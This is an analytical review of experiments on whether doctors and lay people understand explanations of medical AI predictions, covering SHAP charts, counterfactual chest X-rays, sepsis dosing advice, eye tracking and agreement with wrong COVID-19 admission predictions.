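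The wording of the options is a bigger problem, at least for SHAP. "Representative importance" is vague, and someone who knew exactly how SHAP works might hesitate to choose it. The "portion of the predicted risk" option is nearly right for SHAP, whose bars divide up the risk above the baseline. The baseline patient, a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker, presumably has a risk close to zero. A participant who chose this option understood something about SHAP that one who chose "average predicted risk" did not, but both scored zero.

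The "portion" option is plainly wrong for Occlusion-1, as Joyce's 108 points show. A participant who chose the Occlusion-1 definition for a SHAP chart would have made the subtraction error. The researchers classed answers only as correct or incorrect, so we can't tell which misreading is common. The SHAP scores of 32% and 24% may therefore understate how well participants understood the charts, but this is less likely for the Occlusion-1 scores.

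Doctors also may not need to recognise a definition, since plenty of people use percentages competently without being able to define one. A more practical test would be to show doctors Joyce's explanation and ask what QCancer would estimate if she could swallow normally. With Occlusion-1, they can work out the answer, 1.1%, by subtraction, perhaps without being able to pick the matching definition from a list. Until someone runs that test, the experiments support only the conclusion that most people could not identify what the percentages meant shortly after reading a note about them.

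The students are also imperfect stand-ins for clinicians. Their average age was 22, and only 2 of the 69 had ever used a medical AI tool. Experienced GPs have seen many more risk estimates and might do better, but they might not, since nothing in their ordinary work involves averaging over combinations of features. The experiments were prompted by a suspicion that GPs had ignored the earlier bar chart because they didn't understand it, and that suspicion remains untested.

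### What an explanation leaves out

A SHAP chart would not show the answer to the practical question about Joyce, and the correct response would be to say so. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), tested whether people can tell when an explanation doesn't answer a question. They showed explanations to 200 online workers in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that the explanation settled and another that it left open. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation".

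The explanations came from two simple models of diabetes risk, a logistic regression and a decision tree. Xuan and colleagues chose transparent models so that they could make every explanation faithful to the model and rule out inaccurate explanations as a cause of participants' wrong conclusions. Each participant saw four types of explanation, presented as if they concerned different diseases and people, so that nobody could use one to answer questions about another.

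Feature importance was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall. Unlike a SHAP bar plot, it did not describe one patient or show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Participants could therefore tell from it that glucose was the most important factor, but not whether raising someone's body mass index (BMI) and insulin would raise the predicted risk.

A decision surface plots how one person's result changes as two features vary and the rest stay fixed. Participants could look up whether the result would switch to high risk at a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 40. They could not tell whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven features, because the researchers had picked the two at random from those the model used.

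The counterfactual example was a sentence stating that the person would have had a low-risk result with a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 30. As with the decision surface, the statement it left open was that BMI and glucose were the most influential factors. The fourth type was the model itself, shown as an equation with a table of coefficients or as a tree diagram.

The table gives the share of correct answers. For statements left open, the paper's text gives only the counterfactual score. The other three scores are estimates calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

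| Explanation | Statement it settled | Statement it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual example | 53% | 39% |
| Model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Participants also rated how easy each explanation was to understand, on a scale from 1 to 7. The decision surface scored highest. Feature importance scored 0.48 points lower, the counterfactual 0.40 below that, and the model itself 1.39 below the counterfactual. The middle column shows the same order, so in this study people's ratings were a reasonable guide to how well they understood what each explanation did show.

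Participants' ratings were a poor guide to whether they recognised what was missing from an explanation. They rated the decision surface and the feature-importance chart highest and scored best on what these showed, but they also drew unsupported conclusions from them about four times out of five. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easiest explanations are also the most misleading. Their best evidence is the comparison between the decision surface and the counterfactual, because participants judged the same statement about BMI and glucose for both. About 76% wrongly thought the decision surface showed whether the statement was true, compared with 61% for the counterfactual.

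The pattern is less consistent across all four explanation types. The model itself was by far the hardest to understand, but participants were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the decision surface or feature importance. They did notably better only with the counterfactual. The general claim therefore depends heavily on one explanation type, and confusion might account for part of that result. Someone baffled by a counterfactual may answer "cannot infer" to everything, and so get the open statement right without understanding what counterfactuals leave out.

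Xuan and colleagues looked for this kind of default answering and found little of it. Participants chose "cannot infer" an average of 1.875 times in eight questions, and those with low confidence chose it only slightly more often. According to the scores above, about 1.1 of these choices were correct and almost 0.8 were for statements that could be judged from the explanation. Participants thus chose "cannot infer" for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, so they could barely tell the two kinds of statement apart.

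Guessing among three options would give 33%, and three of the four scores for open statements are below that. A shared misreading could explain this, but so could a general reluctance to answer "cannot infer", which many people will see as admitting failure. Asking whether a statement is true also implies that the reader should be able to tell. Both the misreading and the reluctance could matter in a clinic, where a doctor reading a chart is under some pressure to get an answer from it.

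The counterfactual's 53% for settled statements may be too low. One of these statements was that the result would change to low risk if BMI alone dropped to 30, and the official answer was "false". That answer follows if the counterfactual describes the smallest change that works, as Xuan and colleagues define it. But a careful reader might take it as one sufficient change among several and answer "cannot infer". This would be marked wrong, though such caution is sensible with many counterfactual methods.

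Confidence, rated from 0 to 100, averaged 72 for statements the explanation settled and 67 for those it left open, although people scored far lower on the open ones. On settled statements, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly. On open statements, those who answered incorrectly were more confident, and the difference was significant for the feature-importance bar chart and for the model itself. This might be less alarming than it sounds, because a person who answers "cannot infer" has just expressed doubt and may carry it over to the confidence scale.

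Understanding the settled information did not protect people from over-reading: participants who got all four settled statements right did not do significantly better on the open ones than participants who got few right. Participants with more education scored better on both kinds of statement. Those with a technical background scored better only on settled statements, and knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference to either. People who did well on a short test of reading graphs scored slightly worse on settled statements, an odd result that needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. All of these participants were lay people, so how clinicians would compare is unknown.

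As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps. For instance, a reader who sees a feature-importance chart next to a counterfactual does not have to guess which features matter most. They did not test this, and the pairing could backfire if people read too much into both. They doubt that a printed list of limitations would be enough, because any one explanation omits too many things to list. The QCancer experiments also support this doubt, since most participants chose the wrong definition of the percentages even though they had a note explaining them.

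## Counterfactual chest X-rays and predicting what the AI will say

Xuan and colleagues gave their counterfactual examples as sentences. For a scan, the counterfactual is a picture, and the reader has to work out what has changed. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared such pictures with heat maps in an experiment where 118 people predicted whether an AI would label a chest X-ray as pneumonia. Those who saw counterfactual images did far better and were more satisfied with the explanations. But the images stayed on screen during the task and revealed much of the answer, and almost none of the participants worked in health care.

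### How the network alters an X-ray

Mertes and colleagues trained the experiment's AI, an image-classification network, on 10,403 chest X-rays to distinguish normal lungs from lungs with opacity, the cloudy areas that are an important sign of pneumonia. It classified 91.7% of the test images correctly. The team deliberately didn't improve its accuracy further, because people also need to understand an AI when it is wrong.

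The counterfactuals come from a CycleGAN, which combines two generative adversarial networks. One generator learns to turn pneumonia X-rays into healthy-looking ones, and the other learns the reverse. The altered images can't be checked against a correct answer during training, because the data contain no matching X-rays of the same chest with and without pneumonia. Instead, the software converts each altered image back with the other generator and penalises any difference from the original. This discourages the generators from producing an image of a different patient's chest.

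A plain CycleGAN takes no account of the AI it is supposed to explain. It learns how the two groups of X-rays differ, and the AI may use only some of those differences. Mertes and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on the AI's own output. For a pneumonia X-ray $y$ and the generator $F$ that makes it look healthy, the penalty is

$$\left\lVert C(F(y)) - (1, 0) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $C$ is the AI, which outputs one probability for "healthy" and one for "pneumonia". If it gives the altered image a 60% probability of being healthy, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. At 95%, the penalty falls to 0.005.

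With this penalty, the AI's label changed for 94.7% of the test images, compared with 37.8% for a plain CycleGAN. The method worked less well on X-rays with opacity, where the label changed 87.2% of the time, so about one in eight of the images generated from them were not counterfactuals.

The target of (1, 0) means complete certainty, so the generator changes the image more than it needs to. Mertes and colleagues wanted changes that lay people could see. But the picture doesn't show how much clearing of the lung would have been enough to change the label. For experts, they suggest a target close to 50:50, though they had not tested this thoroughly.

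### The prediction task

Mertes and colleagues compared the counterfactual images with two kinds of heat map. LIME hides different patches of an image, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results to find which patches mattered most. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the neurons at each layer until every pixel has a share. Both displays left out evidence against the AI's label, which people in a pilot study had found highly confusing.

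The researchers recruited participants online and randomly assigned each one a type of explanation. Only eight of the 118 had experience in health care. After a tutorial and a quiz, they saw 12 X-rays, each with a slider that faded the original into the heat map or the counterfactual image. In the pilot, people had often projected their own reasoning onto the AI, so the main study asked participants for their own diagnosis before asking them to predict the AI's label. They then learned the AI's label. Anyone who predicted at least two thirds of the labels correctly earned a bonus.

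The choice of X-rays made medical knowledge almost useless for predicting the AI's answers. The AI was wrong about six of the 12 X-rays, labelling three healthy chests as pneumonia and three pneumonia cases as healthy. A perfect diagnostician who assumed that the AI was always right would have scored 50%, the same as expected by chance.

Afterwards, participants described in their own words what the AI relied on when it predicted pneumonia and when it predicted healthy lungs. Raters gave each answer a point if it mentioned cloudiness or clarity, and half a point if it mentioned contrast. Finally, participants filled in questionnaires about satisfaction, trust and other feelings.

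The table gives the advantage of counterfactual images as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 1.5 means the average person in the better group scored higher than about 93% of the other group.

| Measure | Advantage over LRP | Advantage over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's label | 1.47 | 1.55 |
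| Describing the AI's reasoning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the AI | 0.58 | not significant |
| Self-efficacy | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Confidence in own predictions | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Self-efficacy was a single question about how confident people were that they could detect pneumonia with such explanations in future.

Felt understanding and measured comprehension mostly agreed. The group with the best scores was also the most satisfied and confident, and its extra confidence was limited to correct predictions. But participants received feedback after every X-ray, so when they filled in the questionnaires they knew roughly how well they had done and whether they had earned the bonus. Their ratings may partly reflect their scores, which could also explain why the best-scoring group felt less angry and more relaxed than the LRP group. Clinicians who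 rate a display without taking a test don't have this information. The group averages also don't show whether the most confident individuals scored best.

Trust is a possible exception. Mertes and colleagues write that people with LIME predicted the AI's labels much less well than people with counterfactuals but trusted it about as much, and that this trust may be unjustified. However, the paper reports a test statistic of −0.29 with a p-value of 0.07, and that statistic would give a p-value of about 0.77. The two groups' trust was nearly equal if the statistic is right, but if the p-value is right, the counterfactual group may well have trusted the AI more, in line with its better predictions.

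### Whether the task tested understanding

Mertes and colleagues reasonably attribute the advantage to the counterfactual image showing what would have to change for the AI to choose the other label. A heat map only marks where the AI distinguishes cloudy lung from clear lung, which is much the same place whichever label it chooses. If the lung in the counterfactual image becomes cloudier as the slider moves, a reader can infer that cloudiness counts towards pneumonia and that this X-ray had too little of it.

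The reader can also infer the AI's label from the counterfactual, which is supposed to get the opposite label. If the lung becomes clearer, the AI must have labelled the original as pneumonia. Someone who noticed this after a few rounds of feedback could have predicted most of the labels without knowing what the AI would do with a new X-ray. Heat maps did not allow this, especially with the negative evidence removed. In a hospital, the label would already be on the screen, so nobody would need to deduce it. The largest effects in the table therefore show that people could read the direction of the change, which is much simpler than predicting the AI's behaviour.

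The written descriptions are better evidence, because participants had to state a general rule. Participants shown counterfactuals still did better, but by roughly half as much. The marking also treated cloudiness as the right answer because it defined the pneumonia images in the training data, without a check that this particular network used it. Some people with heat maps wrote that the AI looked at the spine, heart, abdomen or armpits, and they received no credit. If the network had learned to use those areas, they had read their maps correctly.

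Every group also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the heat maps helped a little, did nothing or made predictions worse.

### Psychology experiments without explanations on screen

In a stricter test, participants first see explanations, then predict the AI's decisions without them. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) used this test in *Features of Explainability*, with a fictional app that judges whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. The app uses five features: units drunk, drinking time, body weight, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty.

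They divided 127 online participants into three groups. Each person first predicted the app's decision for 40 drivers and saw the correct answer after each prediction. One group also read a counterfactual, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read a causal explanation, for example, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that John was over the limit. All three groups then made predictions for 40 new drivers without feedback or explanations, and finally rated their satisfaction and trust on scales from 8 to 40.

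| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group got nearly four more answers right out of 80 than the control group, a small but statistically significant gain. It got less than two more right than the causal group, which was not a significant difference, but its participants were far more satisfied and trusting. The control group, which received no explanation, was at least as satisfied as the causal group. The accuracy scores don't show that causal explanations were worse than none, though a designer who looked only at the ratings might conclude that they were.

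People improved between the two phases only when asked to consider gender or stomach fullness, which have two possible values each. They did not improve on units, weight or drinking time, which vary by degree. Lung cloudiness also varies by degree, so it may be similarly hard to learn from examples how much cloudiness changes a particular AI's prediction.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, asked people to rate each explanation as they read it, in case a single questionnaire at the end had been too crude. They used the alcohol app and a second fictional app that judges whether chemicals are safe to handle, whose cases contained the same numbers under unfamiliar names. In the first experiment, 177 people read 16 decisions with explanations and then predicted 16 new ones without them. Participants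 rated counterfactuals as clearly more helpful than causal explanations, but predicted about equally well with either (p = 0.71). Accuracy averaged 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%.

Counterfactuals did better in the second experiment, in which 173 people decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical themselves. Those who had read counterfactuals made decisions that matched the app's more often (p = 0.03). But counterfactuals led on eight of the 16 cases and causal explanations on six. People did better with counterfactuals when the app's verdict was "safe" and with causal explanations when it was "unsafe". In both situations, the explanation that mentioned the danger worked better, so the benefit may have little to do with counterfactuals as such.

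In the last two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, the app was wrong every time, and counterfactuals no longer had an advantage in ratings or accuracy. After reading 16 wrong decisions about drivers, people still tended to predict that the app would judge new drivers correctly, and only 42% of their predictions matched its output. The figure was 52% for chemicals, which they knew nothing about, even though they were more confident about the drivers. Mertes and colleagues saw similar projection in their pilot. Clinicians usually see AI output about their own specialty, so they may be especially inclined to assume that a faulty system reasons as they do, though these experiments didn't test anyone on medical cases.

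These results are compatible with the X-ray experiment, because Celar and Byrne's counterfactual and causal sentences differed mainly in wording, while a counterfactual X-ray contains information that a heat map lacks. But people in both sets of experiments liked counterfactuals, and in Celar and Byrne's, counterfactuals improved accuracy little or not at all over causal explanations once the explanations were no longer visible.

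### Changes that the AI ignores

A change in a counterfactual X-ray, like the smoother lesion in the altered mammogram, may reflect what the generator has learned about patients rather than what the AI uses. For instance, very ill patients often have monitoring wires on their chests, so a generator might add faint wires along with the cloudiness. A reader couldn't tell which of the two had changed the AI's label.

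The figures for the plain CycleGAN suggest this is a real concern. It learned to make X-rays resemble the other group, yet the AI kept its original label for 62% of them. Many of the changes must have been irrelevant to the AI's decision or too weak to alter it. The added penalty ensures that most of the final images contain some change that affects the decision, but it doesn't remove the changes that have no effect.

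Different AI models can also label the same altered image differently. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) scored one set of counterfactuals with six independently trained models. Depending on the model, the label for fluid around the lung flipped in 32.0% to 47.2% of cases. A radiologist could therefore find a counterfactual convincing even though the hospital's own AI would not have changed its label.

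Kelly and colleagues found more serious faults when they retrained the GANterfactual software on brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. On two pixel-by-pixel measures, every altered brain scan differed from its original at least as much as 99% of pairs of images in the dataset differed from each other. An overall shift in brightness could cause this without any change in anatomy, but it would still make the relevant difference hard to find. The altered images were also unusually similar to one another, which Kelly and colleagues take as evidence that the generator had learned a single transformation and applied it to every image.

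They were promoting a rival method, used the software's default settings, and had brain scans from only 110 patients. The chest X-ray version had much more training data and may be better. A stock transformation could even help lay people in a prediction task, since the same visible change would mean the same label each time. But it would tell a doctor little about why the AI had given a particular patient that label.

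### Evidence from clinicians

Mertes and colleagues chose lay people because someone who can't read an X-ray depends entirely on the explanation. A radiologist, who already knows that pneumonia looks cloudy, has less to learn from a picture of it. The researchers warn that experts might find the changes in the counterfactual images exaggerated.

In their review, Ud Din and colleagues rely on this experiment with non-experts to support counterfactual examples, but they overstate its results. They write that counterfactuals beat both kinds of heat map on every measure, including trust, although the difference in trust from LIME was not significant. They also count the experiment as evidence of what clinicians prefer, but each participant saw only one type of explanation and so could not state a preference. The two other studies they highlight in this category, with 10 and 16 participants, tested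 arguments for and against a diagnosis, and similar past cases, rather than altered scans.

A small test with radiologists gave a much weaker result. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists with 2 and 12 years of experience rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in an AI's findings on 240 X-rays. Half of the findings were false positives. They saw each X-ray once with three heat maps and once with a short looping video in which the feature the AI had used gradually disappeared. The video came with a heat map of the changes.

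A good explanation should raise confidence in correct findings and lower it in wrong ones. The videos raised confidence by 0.15 points on a five-point scale for correct findings (p = 0.01) and by 0.04 points for wrong ones (p = 0.57). The gap therefore widened by only 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers concede that false positives remained hard to detect.

The videos seemed more useful for suspected masses, where readers' confidence rose by 0.25 points for correct findings and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. The AI sometimes mistook a port, a device implanted under the skin, for a mass, and seeing the port shrink in the video made the mistake obvious. One radiologist also came to suspect that the AI was detecting pneumothorax from the chest tube, the shortcut that a coarse heat map can easily hide. These examples show what a counterfactual image can reveal, but two readers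 and six types of finding are too few to establish how often it would help.

Newer tests with clinicians mostly check whether the images look right. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), five ophthalmologists sorted 20 real and 20 counterfactual photographs of the retina into healthy and diseased. They correctly classified 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactuals, which suggests that the edits contained signs of disease that doctors recognise. The study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference in accuracy. For *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience reviewed 70 counterfactual and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which, and six radiologists assessed another 100 synthetic images. The researchers did not analyse how the AI's predictions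 changed between each original and its counterfactual, because they thought this would reveal little about what the AI had learned.

Both tests measured whether the counterfactuals are plausible, without having clinicians predict what the AI would do with another patient. Greater realism might make such predictions harder, since Kelly and colleagues argue that a highly realistic picture can obscure the evidence the AI used. They have not yet tested their own, less realistic images with clinicians.

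Some clinicians doubt the idea of a counterfactual, regardless of image quality. Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from fields including general practice, radiology and surgery, and showed them a simple example of three kinds of explanation for tabular data. Like the nurses and physicians in the American survey, they tended to prefer displays of each feature's contribution, though two said they were already familiar with these. The clinicians thought counterfactuals took longer to understand but could offer more insight.

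One objection was that a counterfactual draws attention away from the patient being treated and toward other patients. This is true of methods that borrow measurements from other people's records. It applies less to an altered X-ray, which starts from the patient's own chest, but the healthy lung it shows is still invented and may not match how the patient's lung looked before the illness. Another concern was causality.

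The clinicians also asked why the software should show this patient when endless others were possible. Röber and colleagues link this to the distance measure, which determines which alternative counts as closest. For X-rays, the answer also depends on the generator's training data and on how certain the altered label has to be. A radiologist who sees only one altered image cannot tell how different it would have been with other settings.

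## Ratings compared with decisions in intensive care and COVID-19 admission

The clinicians who assessed counterfactual images made no treatment decisions, so the tests could not show whether a misreading would affect a patient's care. Researchers in intensive care have studied treatment decisions directly by asking doctors to prescribe drug doses with and without an AI's advice. They measured how much the doses differed and compared this with how useful the doctors said the explanations were.

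### Drug doses for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors give fluid through a vein and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient. The AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, recommends doses of both. It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and uses past outcomes to estimate the best treatment for each group.

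Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 patient cases on a computer, the first four for practice. For each patient, the doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw what doctors had prescribed for similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses chosen under each condition.

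| Added information | Difference in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Each difference is the size of the change, up or down, from the dose that doctors chose with the patient data alone. The AI's advice changed the doses of both drugs by a statistically significant amount. Adding the explanation had no detectable further effect, though the change in fluid dose varied so much that the experiment could have missed a modest one.

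Afterwards, the doctors rated how useful the explanations were from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.22 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. A doctor's rating did not predict how closely that doctor followed the advice that came with an explanation, and Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports may not be a valid way to assess explanations.

The warning is fair, but the lack of correlation between doctors' ratings of the explanations and how closely they followed the AI is hard to interpret. One doctor may find an explanation useful because it persuades her to follow good advice, while another finds it useful because it exposes bad advice. Both would rate it highly, but only the first would prescribe close to the AI's dose. With enough doctors of both kinds, the correlation could be zero even if every rating were accurate. Each doctor also saw only a few explained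 recommendations, so the measure of how closely an individual followed them is noisy. As a group, the doctors seem to have judged the explanations correctly, since they said the explanations were not very useful and the explanations barely changed what they prescribed.

Nobody tested whether the doctors understood the explanation, which is easy to misread. The explanation listed the five features on which the patient came closest to the average of the group the AI had chosen. If heart rate is on the list, the patient's heart rate is typical of that group. This doesn't mean the AI recommends more fluid because of the heart rate. The dose depends on how earlier patients in the group fared, which the list doesn't show. Several doctors commented that the features made no physiological sense. They may have noticed a real weakness in the AI or mistaken the list for medical reasons for the dose.

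Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, tested the same system with 24 US intensive-care clinicians, who each thought aloud while treating four patients. They treated the first patient without the AI and the second with its recommendation as text. For the third they also saw a SHAP chart, and for the fourth a chart comparing alternative treatments.

Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with text alone, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, and clinicians who had not seen the recommendation chose the same treatment 33% of the time. Each clinician made one decision per version, so these percentages correspond to ten and eight decisions out of 24.

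Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the tool may also have raised the ratings. The 42% figure is not necessarily too low, because the researchers picked patients for whom the AI's advice departed from usual practice, and nobody knows which treatment would have been better. Similarly, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found that nurses and shift planners generally liked the explanations from a tool that suggests changes to nurses' shifts, but did not accept significantly more of its advice.

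One doctor in the American study was surprised that the SHAP chart included a change in blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, but not central venous pressure (CVP). "I assumed it was based on the CVP," the doctor said of the recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues had trained separate models to predict which of the 750 groups a patient belonged to, and the chart showed the five features that contributed most to that prediction. This explained the recommended dose indirectly at best, but the doctor read the chart as a list of reasons for the recommendation, a mistake that a usefulness rating would not have revealed.

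### Eye tracking and dangerous doses

Eye tracking can show whether doctors looked at an explanation, which they must do to understand it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tracked doctors' gaze in a simulated intensive-care ward with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Thirty-eight doctors took part, and the eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of them.

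Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses and four explanations at once, and the doctor could change the prescription. The researchers had invented the recommendations, four safe and two dangerously high or low. One explanation described how much better the recommended treatment was than the alternatives. The others gave the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important features, and the three past cases that had most influenced the AI.

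The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a significant difference. The explanations received 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, which was not a significant difference. The doctors evidently noticed something odd about the dangerous doses, but there was no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to find out what it was. Nagendran and colleagues therefore question whether explanations protect patients from bad advice.

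The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect a difference in attention to the explanations, and the number of fixations was a quarter higher with unsafe advice (94) than with safe advice (75). They attribute almost all the extra attention on the screen to the recommendation itself. But if 94 and 75 are averages per explanation, as the wording suggests, the four explanations together received 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or nearly 30%. The difference between safe and unsafe advice may also seem smaller than it is because the first patient always came with safe advice, and doctors may have looked at the display more when it was new to them.

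A bigger problem is that the explanations for a given patient were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or dangerous, so doctors could not use them to tell which it was. No real AI produced the explanations either, so they could be plausible but could not be faithful. The experiment shows how doctors divided their attention, but not whether a faithful explanation would have helped them recognise a bad dose.

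The doctors' ratings again predicted their behaviour poorly. They rated the explanations as a whole at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of the individual explanations did not correlate with how often they looked at each one. They gave the past cases only 1.4, the only rating significantly below the overall score. Yet relative to its size on the screen, this explanation received the most attention, 6.1 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 3.3 times for the list of features. The doctors may have needed longer to read it because it contained a lot of text, while the feature list was mostly graphical.

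Doctors can therefore look more at an explanation because they are interested, because they are confused or just because the text is longer. They may only glance at a bar plot because they understand it, or because they wrongly think they do, for example by mistaking a SHAP value for a share of the risk. The doctors also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI displays as when looking at the patient, monitor and chart. People usually blink more when they are concentrating less, so the doctors may not have been reading carefully during some of the fixations.

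People can even look straight at something without noticing it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

Records of how often people open an explanation are no better than ratings as evidence that they understand it. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed a scheduling tool's SHAP explanations, and nurses who used them more tended to be more satisfied. The researchers note that they did not test whether the nurses interpreted the explanations correctly.

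The decisions of all 38 doctors in the simulation are more reassuring. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked them whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give the recommended doses automatically. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For another 9% of the unsafe ones, they did not stop the AI but asked for a second opinion. The doctors were good at spotting dangerous advice, but medical knowledge alone could explain this, because the unsafe doses were extreme and every doctor saw the explanations.

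Rejecting a recommendation does not mean that it had no effect. To measure the AI's influence on a dose, the researchers used the formula

$$w = \frac{d_\text{final} - d_\text{initial}}{d_\text{AI} - d_\text{initial}}$$

Here $d_\text{initial}$ and $d_\text{final}$ are the doctor's doses before and after seeing the AI's advice, and $d_\text{AI}$ is the dose it recommends. The influence is 0 if the doctor keeps the initial dose and 1 if the doctor adopts the AI's dose. If a doctor first prescribes 100 ml of fluid per hour, the AI recommends 300 and the doctor settles on 150, the influence is 50/200 = 0.25.

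Safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly on this measure, although the doctors were far more likely to stop the unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted by 40 ml per hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. A doctor may therefore refuse a dangerous dose but still move part of the way towards it. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would probably prevent some of the harm in a real ward.

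### Agreement with wrong advice on COVID-19 admission

A decision to admit a patient to hospital can at least be compared with what happened, whereas there is no agreed right dose in sepsis. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) used the records of COVID-19 patients from a hospital in Pavia, Italy. They asked ten clinicians there, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases, to assess AI predictions of whether these patients needed admission. Each clinician saw ten patients, and half of the predictions were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were wrong, but not which.

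For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations in random order. One was a SHAP plot for a black-box model. Another was a decision tree, produced by a method called AraucanaXAI, that approximated the same model with a series of yes-or-no questions. The third was a Bayesian network, a separate model that shows how features and outcome depend on one another in a diagram of linked probabilities. The clinicians had watched a video on how to read all three. They rated from 1 to 6 whether each explanation was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them make a proper decision. They then said which explanation they found most suitable and whether they agreed with the prediction.

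SHAP scored highest on both ratings and was the favourite in 58% of the assessments. Infectious-disease specialists chose it 72% of the time, while emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and the decision tree 36% of the time. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors follow in their heads.

The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. Bergomi and colleagues do not give separate figures for correct and wrong predictions, but the design sets a minimum for the wrong ones. Let $r$ be the share of correct predictions that the clinicians accepted, and $w$ the share of wrong ones. As half of the predictions were wrong,

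$$\frac{r + w}{2} = 0.86, \quad \text{so} \quad w = 1.72 - r$$

Since $r$ can't be more than 1, $w$ is at least 0.72. The ten clinicians made 100 assessments and agreed with the prediction in 86 of them. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones. If they accepted only 90% of the correct predictions, they accepted 82% of the wrong ones.

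The same calculation gives the minimum number of wrong predictions each clinician accepted. Each saw ten predictions, five of them wrong. The clinicians who agreed least often accepted seven, so at least two of those were wrong. Anyone who agreed with all ten accepted all five wrong ones. The two clinicians who had expressed scepticism about AI still agreed with nine out of ten, so each accepted at least four wrong predictions.

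The 72% cannot be read as a rate of over-reliance, because some of the clinicians may have agreed with the AI after careful thought and would have made the same choice without it. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the decision doctors had made during the pandemic, but that decision was not necessarily right. Hospitals were under great pressure, and doctors could reasonably disagree about a borderline patient. Comments from two clinicians who thought aloud suggest that the wrongly predicted cases were much harder to judge.

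The order of the cases could also have raised agreement. Everyone saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, because the researchers did not want early errors to turn people against the AI. By the time the errors began, the clinicians had good reason to trust it. In practice, an AI that has been right for weeks may also make doctors less watchful, but it would not then suddenly get half of its predictions wrong.

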